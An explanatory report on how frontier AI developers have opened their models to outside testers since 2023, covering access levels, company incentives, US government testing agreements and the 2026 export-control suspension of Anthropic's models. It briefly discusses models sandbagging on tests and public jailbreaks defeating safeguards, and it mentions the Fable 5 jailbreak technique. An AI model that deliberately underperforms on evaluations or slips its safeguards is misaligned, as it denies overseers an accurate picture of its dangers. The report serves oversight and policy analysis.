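# How frontier AI developers have given outsiders access to their models since 2023, and what their choices reveal

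## What access means and why a company might grant it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most let customers pay to use their best models but keep the models' weights, the very large files of numbers that make up each model, on their own servers. A customer can type a question and read the answer, but anyone who wants to know more, such as whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen once the developer has switched off its refusals, needs the company's permission.

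Since 2023 companies have given that permission through several access channels, which are standing routes for outsiders to test or study a developer's models. The channels include testing agreements with governments, work with private evaluators, contributions to a US national research resource, free credits for academics and in-house fellowships. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluation as still dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. Because the companies have had so much freedom to set these terms, the terms are evidence of what they wanted.

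### Seven features of an arrangement

Depth of access is how much an outsider sees. It ranges from ordinary use of a public model to access to unreleased models, company documents and the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning text a model writes before it answers.

Pre-release access lets a tester report a danger before the public can use the model, but a few days may not be enough to find one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

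Developers also usually choose their outside testers, so a company could favour those it expects to be gentle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, calls for standard terms of engagement to stop firms from shopping for favourable auditors. Researchers who test a model uninvited risk losing their access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.

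Who chooses what to test is a separate matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes outsiders who check a company's own tests from those who bring their own methods. A tester who only re-runs the company's tests will not find a danger the company never thought to look for, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors set their own metrics and criteria.

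According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment, as cash or API credits (prepaid use of a model through its programming interface), and never makes it depend on the result. Some assessors decline it, which is understandable, since an evaluator that relies on a developer's fees has a reason to want the next contract, whatever the terms of this one.

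Publication rights determine who decides whether an outsider's findings are published, and in what form. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside its policy require testers to submit work for review and get written approval before publishing. They also class as confidential anything a tester discovered by using a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay covered for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published after going through it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends instead that the evaluator keep editorial control and the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive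 material.

The last issue is the right to withdraw. The same paper mentions exit clauses that would let a developer leave an evaluation before the findings are published. If the public never learns that the developer left, this is called a silent exit. The worst results may then be missing from the published reports, and readers would have no way to tell how many.

### Three levels of depth

Depth is the hardest of the seven features to compare, because companies mean very different things by "access". The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues offers a scale of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. It combines what a tester can do to the model, what the company explains about the model and how long the tester has.

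| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, including from versions with reduced safeguards; raw chain of thought; the option of turning safety filters off | System prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
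| AL2, "grey-box" | All of AL1, plus further training on the tester's own data and the probabilities behind each word | Also the methods of the company's internal tests and non-public settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | All of AL2, plus the model's internal states, which the tester can read and alter | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

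At AL1, a tester might ask a model with reduced safeguards about growing a virus. In such a model, the developer has weakened or removed the refusals or filters. If the answers are poor, the raw chain of thought can help show whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it. But the tester sees only the answers to questions that somebody thought to ask.

AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model produces a particular dangerous sentence once in ten thousand tries, a tester with black-box access would need about ten thousand queries to expect to see it once. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can calculate that rate almost at once by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. Further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting leaves hidden, which gives testers a better estimate of the worst the model could do if misused.

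With AL3, the tester can look inside the model for signs that it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers have done this with models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed commercial model, and of no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They judged that companies could already provide AL2.

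The paper matches the levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. It acknowledges that others may read the code differently. It also warns that one kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find from the outside, even for a tester who has the full training data, and deeper access is of little use to a tester who has only a week.

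All three levels concern access to a model, so they do not cover how a company supervises the AI agents its own staff use or whether its security controls work. To examine these, Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which evaluators typically work in the developer's offices with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. A company can therefore give outsiders deep access to its models but little to its organisation, or the reverse.

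### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Companies had promised outside testing well before anyone drew up such a scale. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) reported. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and to drawing on independent experts for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then available. The listed risks included biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The stated reasons for the commitment were better products, public confidence and national security. The companies meant the commitments to last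 until regulation covered the same issues.

The Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the agreements did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which again includes external red-teaming. The signatories agreed that their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part, a promise a company could keep without involving any of them.

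The companies' safety policies still use similar wording. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, which provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for it "when available and feasible". Each company could therefore still decide most of the seven features case by case.

### Six possible incentives

A developer might open its models to outsiders for several reasons, and it has at least one strong reason to keep them closed. Each reason leads to a different pattern of choices.

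*Outside expertise* is the plainest motive. Developers employ more machine-learning engineers than virologists, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may lack both the data and the knowledge to test a model in highly specialised or classified fields. OpenAI adds that outsiders guard against a developer merely confirming what it already believes. A company with this motive can be expected to seek out specialists where its own staff are weakest, pay them, give them models with reduced safeguards and bring them in early enough for it to fix the problems they find. It would care little whether anyone published the results.

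*Standing with government* covers what a company gains when officials see it as cooperative: lighter rules, public contracts, and releases that nobody blocks. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to mounting public and political pressure when they promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators. If this motive dominates, government bodies should get more access than private testers of equal skill, and governments with power over the company should get more than governments without it. Companies should also make most of their offers when laws are pending or administrations are changing.

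A company might grant access to gain *public credibility*, because people trust an outsider's assurance that a model is safe more than the developer's own. This motive should lead the company to choose testers with recognised names, time their work to product launches, quote them in launch documents and allow some publication, since customers can't be persuaded by a test they never hear about. However, the easiest way to gain credibility is to use a tester who looks independent and finds little, so a company's willingness to let a damaging report appear shows whether it wants scrutiny or an endorsement.

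A company may grant access for *talent and research*, to get new ideas and meet future employees. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for early use of its next models, in the hope of fresh perspectives, new evaluations and pointers to where safety research should go. A company with this motive would probably take open applications, make many small awards, favour topics close to its own research agenda, let researchers publish easily and offer jobs to a fair number of them afterwards. It would rarely give deep access to unreleased models, except to people already working inside the company.

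*Control over information and cost* gives companies a reason to limit access. Outsiders can leak secrets, sometimes without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. Testing also takes up staff time and can delay a launch, and the findings can embarrass the company or create legal risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recall that a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so a company may hesitate to let anyone write its weaknesses down. A company with this incentive should prefer short visits, confidentiality agreements, approval over publications and exit clauses. If it grants deep access, it should prefer to do so on its own premises and machines. The Frontier Model Forum's principle is to provide "only the minimum information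 necessary".

The sixth incentive is *concern about catastrophic risk*. People who lead or work at a developer may believe that their models could help someone kill many people or could escape human control, and may want outsiders to catch what they miss. If this concern motivates a company, we would expect it to give deeper access as its models become more dangerous, and to include models that it uses internally and never sells. We would also expect it to give testers access early enough for their findings to delay a release, and a way to warn the authorities if it ignored them. It should do all this even when no official or journalist is paying attention.

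These patterns overlap. A company's decision to give a biosecurity group early access could be explained equally well by a desire for outside expertise, concern about catastrophic risk, or interest in its standing with government. Within the company, the safety team that invites an evaluator and the lawyers who draft the contract may also want different things, and the terms can reflect a compromise between them.

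### Reading motives from choices

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. If Yolanda buys blueberries at a stall where strawberries cost the same, an onlooker would conclude that she prefers blueberries. That conclusion fails if the strawberries had sold out, or if she wrongly thought they were mouldy. In the economic model that *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* describes, a person's constraints and beliefs determine which options they consider feasible, and they choose the one they rank highest. An observer therefore needs to know which options the person thought they had before inferring a preference from the choice.

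How much a choice costs also affects what it reveals. Taking a free strawberry from the stallholder shows little more than that Yolanda doesn't dislike strawberries, while paying three times as much for blueberries shows much more about her preferences. Similarly, any of the six incentives, including the wish to keep outsiders at a distance, could explain a gift of credits too small to matter to a company's finances. Far fewer could explain holding back a finished model for a month while testers complete their work, because the delay costs the company revenue.

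Scholars of international relations apply similar reasoning to promises. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to follow through. It describes four kinds. A public commitment to test models ties the sender's hands, because breaking it would be embarrassing. Money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost. Continuing verification carries instalment costs, which fall due in the future. Research into more interpretable models has a reducible cost, which the sender may recover over time. By this measure, a promise to involve outsiders "as appropriate" is a weak signal, because it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

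A company that denies testers white-box access may value its secrets more than safety, or it may sincerely expect a leak. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the weights on its own servers or by having testers work on site. As these safeguards become easier to adopt, it becomes harder to attribute a refusal to security alone.

Law also affects what a company's choices reveal about its motives, because it removes options. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028 according to Kalkar and colleagues. Once that requirement applies, hiring an auditor will show only that a company obeys the law, and evidence of its motives will have to come from any access it grants beyond the legal minimum.

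## Testing agreements with the US government, 2024 to May 2026

The US government first gained standing access to unreleased AI models through agreements with their developers. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Biden administration had set up the institute after its 2023 executive order on AI.

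According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. NIST did not explain what counted as a major new model, how long before release testers would get it, or how much more access they would have than paying customers. The memorandums were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so a company could have stopped sending models without breaching a contract.

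NIST presented the memorandums as building on the voluntary commitments of 2023, which had not specified who would do the outside testing. Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, argued that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". The timing may also have mattered, since Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the deals amid a growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California.

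### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the memorandums, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute's staff had already tested it, alongside a British team that ran its own tests, and had shared the findings with Anthropic. Four weeks after the release, the institute published a technical report and a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The summary describes the access before release as lasting "a limited period" and doesn't give the number of days.

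The testers compared the new model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The US team reported these results:

| Area | Test | New model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice questions about research tasks | About level with the other models | Well below human experts in most cases |
| Biology, with tools | Research questions, with access to bioinformatics software | Better than the model alone | At times above human experts |
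| Hacking | 40 public cybersecurity challenges | Solved 32.5% | Best other model solved 35% |
| AI development | Public tasks in making a machine-learning model faster or better, where 100% is the most that humans achieved | Averaged 57% | Best other model averaged 48% |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse | Gave answers it should have refused in most cases | None given |

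The new model solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges (32.5%), only one fewer than the comparison model's 14 (35%). NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

In biology, the model looked much weaker than human experts on the multiple-choice questions alone. When the institute gave it software that biologists use, it sometimes beat the experts. Someone trying to misuse the model might well have such software, so the test with tools is probably the better guide to the danger.

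The safeguards did badly against publicly available jailbreaks. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that developers may have further defences against misuse. The result applied only to the version of the safeguards the institute tested. NIST's summary does not mention any changes Anthropic made after seeing the findings, so a reader can't tell whether the test made the released model safer.

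The testers asked the model questions, gave it tasks that required software tools, had experts watch it work and tried to break its safeguards. They could do all this with black-box access, the shallowest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues later described. NIST called the findings preliminary and acknowledged that more time and resources could have broadened them.

In December 2024 the two institutes published a similar report on a version of OpenAI's o1. It covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but this time not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

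### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute worked on national security before the Trump administration took office. On 20 November 2024, the day after it published the Claude results, it announced a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. They were to test models for risks in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

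The task force gave the institute something to offer the companies in return for access. A developer would have much more trouble recruiting people who may lawfully discuss nuclear weapons design than hiring a virologist.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" suggests that CAISI would give dangers testers can show today priority over those researchers expect from later models,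 such as loss of human control.

Lutnick also made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government and gave it the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. These roles are in tension with testing, because CAISI would be defending the American companies whose models it checked for faults. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including whether they contained backdoors.

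Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In a statement MacKenzie published for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, its president, Brad Carson, saw the centre as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) interpreted the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

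The testing supports Carson more than Carvao. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, along with national security tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Most of these are similar to the tests run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Carvao has a better case on public accountability, because much of what CAISI later published concerned Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek and, in July 2026, GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* found that the model's overall capabilities matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it. Its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. These comparisons help officials judge how far ahead American companies are,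 but the public can't learn from them what CAISI found when an American company sent it an unreleased model.

### The agreements of 5 May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with announced testing agreements to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described access to models before and after release, much as in 2024. The government had also renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The government did not publish the old and new terms side by side, so outsiders could not see what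 either company had gained or given up.

NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had still not released. That is an average of about two a month since the first memorandums. The total may include tests of released models, because NIST gave it right after describing work done both before and after release. NIST did not break the total down by company or say how long the tests took.

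Developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. This is deeper access than ordinary use of a public model, and it allows a better test of what a model can do. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester learns that the refusal works but not how much help the model could have given. That matters because users can get around refusals. In the 2024 test, public jailbreaks got past most of Claude's refusals, so a determined user could have reached whatever abilities they were blocking.

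NIST reported another example of this practice. When CAISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models whose weights are private, it tested the American ones with their "system-level safeguards" disabled. These safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters that screen questions and answers. With them off, an American model doesn't look weaker at hacking merely because a filter blocked its answers.

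The 2026 agreements also allowed testing in classified environments. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing. Lutnick's 2025 statement put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may run the classified ones. NIST said that evaluators from across the government could take part and that they gave feedback through the TRAINS task force.

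Classified testing lets weapons experts ask questions they could never include in a public report, but it also makes the results harder to check. Outside scientists can't repeat a test they aren't allowed to see, and a company may have few employees with the clearance to read the findings.

On 4 May, the day before the announcement, *The New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an executive order to increase its oversight of AI, and that one proposal included government review of new models. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relayed that White House officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the previous week. Anthropic was also talking to the government about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to MeriTalk.

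Google DeepMind may therefore have known when it signed that compulsory review was possible. But the companies and CAISI could have begun negotiating long before that week, and the report did not mention Microsoft or xAI among the companies briefed. The dates are consistent with White House pressure, but they don't prove that it caused the signings.

Microsoft's stated aims were technical. It committed to working with government scientists on tests for unexpected behaviour and to developing shared datasets and workflows for evaluation, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. These commitments are consistent with wanting outside expertise, though a company would have good reason to describe its motives this way whatever they were.

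CAISI's leadership was unsettled throughout this period. Its director, Chris Fall, was new to the job. His predecessor, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had reportedly been pushed out after four days, according to Axios. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised an account in The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre at around the same time. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A company dealing with CAISI in May 2026 was therefore probably also dealing with the White House.

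### The request to Meta

The five agreements left out Meta, which had launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026. On 23 June *The New York Times* reported that the administration had been emailing Meta to press it to submit its models for review. Singh reported for Reuters that Meta was by then the only major US developer without an agreement. Meta told Reuters that it shared the administration's goal of "U.S. leadership on robust and secure frontier AI", and that it was still settling some details but hoped to sign soon.

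Meta did not say which details. It had promised outside testing in the 2023 commitments, so it had already accepted the principle. It could have objected to the length of the review, the handling of its secrets or something else.

The request also shows that the reviews had become less than fully voluntary. Meta could refuse, but the administration had noticed that it was not taking part. Stanciuc, in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), called the reviews voluntary "at least in name". Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, the organisations chosen to use a powerful model before its general release.

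Amazon also signed the 2023 commitments and, like Meta, was not among the five developers with announced agreements, so Meta was not the only apparent holdout. As of early December 2026, neither company was publicly reported to have signed an agreement, but this is only weak evidence that they hadn't. In August, Meta joined Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies at a meeting in Washington about a new framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part, so Meta could have accepted some form of review without the public knowing.

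### Secret terms and voluntary results

Neither the government nor the companies have published the text of any of these agreements. The announcements describe the depth of access in broad terms and confirm that testing can begin before release. They leave out how many days testers get, whether either side pays the other, who approves publication and whether a company can withdraw without the public finding out. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with private testers, so outsiders know more about those contracts on each of these points than about its agreement with the US government.

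Most of the results are secret too. The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 include methods and scores that readers can examine, but the count of more than 40 evaluations shows only roughly how much testing CAISI has done. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon could be dangerous. But CAISI could withhold those details and still reveal which models it tested, for how long and whether it found a serious problem.

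Less information became public later in 2026. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, an arrangement that raised concerns about their independence. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with the administration's new terminology, which DiMolfetta and Heckman describe in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026). Its duties were almost unchanged, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers.

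The main criticism of the agreements is that nothing binds the companies. The government has not announced any score at which a developer must delay a release, or any penalty for releasing a model after a bad result. The June 2026 order did not make safety tests compulsory either. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that Trump had postponed signing the order for two weeks over concerns that it could stifle innovation.

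The government argues that testing can be useful even when companies aren't required to take part. In its May announcement, NIST said the agreements helped the government and companies share information, led companies to improve their products voluntarily, and gave officials a clear understanding of what AI could do. It added that the terms were flexible so that testers could respond quickly as the technology changed.

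This argument has some merit. A company that fears a ban has a reason to show the government as little as it can, and developers have handed over unreleased models with their safeguards removed. Officials who know what a model can do can also warn hospitals or power companies before criminals get access to it, even if the developer changes nothing. The argument is weakest when acting on a finding would mean delaying a launch. NIST's announcement included no example of a company that had delayed or withheld a model because of what CAISI found.

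## US government influence over early releases since June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their best hacking models before the government asked them to. In the spring of 2026, each company chose which organisations could use such a model for defence and set its own terms. In June, federal officials began to influence who got new models and when.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

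On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

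The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could search their own and open-source code for weaknesses and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for the model.

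On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing in over 15 countries, some in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these members would affect more than 100 million people. Each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

OpenAI let in more people but varied what they could do. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Suppose a security engineer wants to check that a patch for a published flaw works. At the default level, GPT-5.5 refuses to write the attack code. If OpenAI has vetted the engineer for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, GPT-5.5 writes the code but won't use it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI previewed on 7 May for defenders of critical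 infrastructure, will also help use the code on a live system. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI soon grouped the three levels under the name Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* reported that Trusted Access had grown to thousands of individuals and organisations, including Cisco, Oracle and Cloudflare. OpenAI had argued that access should depend on verification, and that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

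Members of both programmes were given access so that they could protect software. A bank in Glasswing looks for vulnerabilities in its own systems, whereas a government tester such as CAISI tries to find out how dangerous the model is. The bank may also notice that the model's safeguards are weak, but Anthropic didn't give it access for that purpose.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic announced its expansion. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review with these steps:

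1. Agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask about a model they are still building.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
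4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although some news reports said they end at public release. If the partners then used it for two weeks before the launch, the public could wait more than six weeks. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer just three days. The full period contains about 21 business days, slightly more than the 20 in the EU's code.

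The order leaves out several terms that would matter to a tester. It requires protection for the developer's secrets but doesn't specify whether officials get the raw chain of thought or a model with reduced safeguards. It sets no score at which a developer must hold a model back, and it doesn't require anyone to publish results. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the review.

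The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Agencies therefore can't use the review as a legal basis for requiring licences, but they keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls.

The signed order was a milder version of a draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May but rejected hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The other notable change gave Commerce Secretary Lutnick a formal role, whereas the draft had named only the director of NIST.

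BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry but considered the two documents practically the same. He is right that their structure is similar, since the government still sets the threshold and helps choose the partners. But a developer that releases a new model every few months would have had good reason to worry about a three-month review.

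The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. Participants might face probing questions about their models' design and training data. Gathering these details in federal systems could also create a new target for hackers.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

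On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to stop it helping with hacking. Only a small group of vetted partners got Mythos 5 itself. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking help.

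Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The directive covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. He invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and Anthropic doesn't normally export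 them.

The government seems to have acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, though some had a business interest in getting the models back. One worked for Nvidia, a Glasswing partner.

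According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If so, the dispute was partly about who should get early access, which Anthropic had until then decided for itself.

The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, and wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirements for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export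 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, with usage capped at half the normal weekly limits for the first week.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

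While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

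On 25 June news broke that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the national cyber director's office had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

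OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company wrote that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Altman, its chief executive, described a larger government role in a memo to employees quoted by Quartz (2026), writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer". That kind of approval would let officials turn a partner away, whereas only telling them who the partners are leaves the choice with OpenAI.

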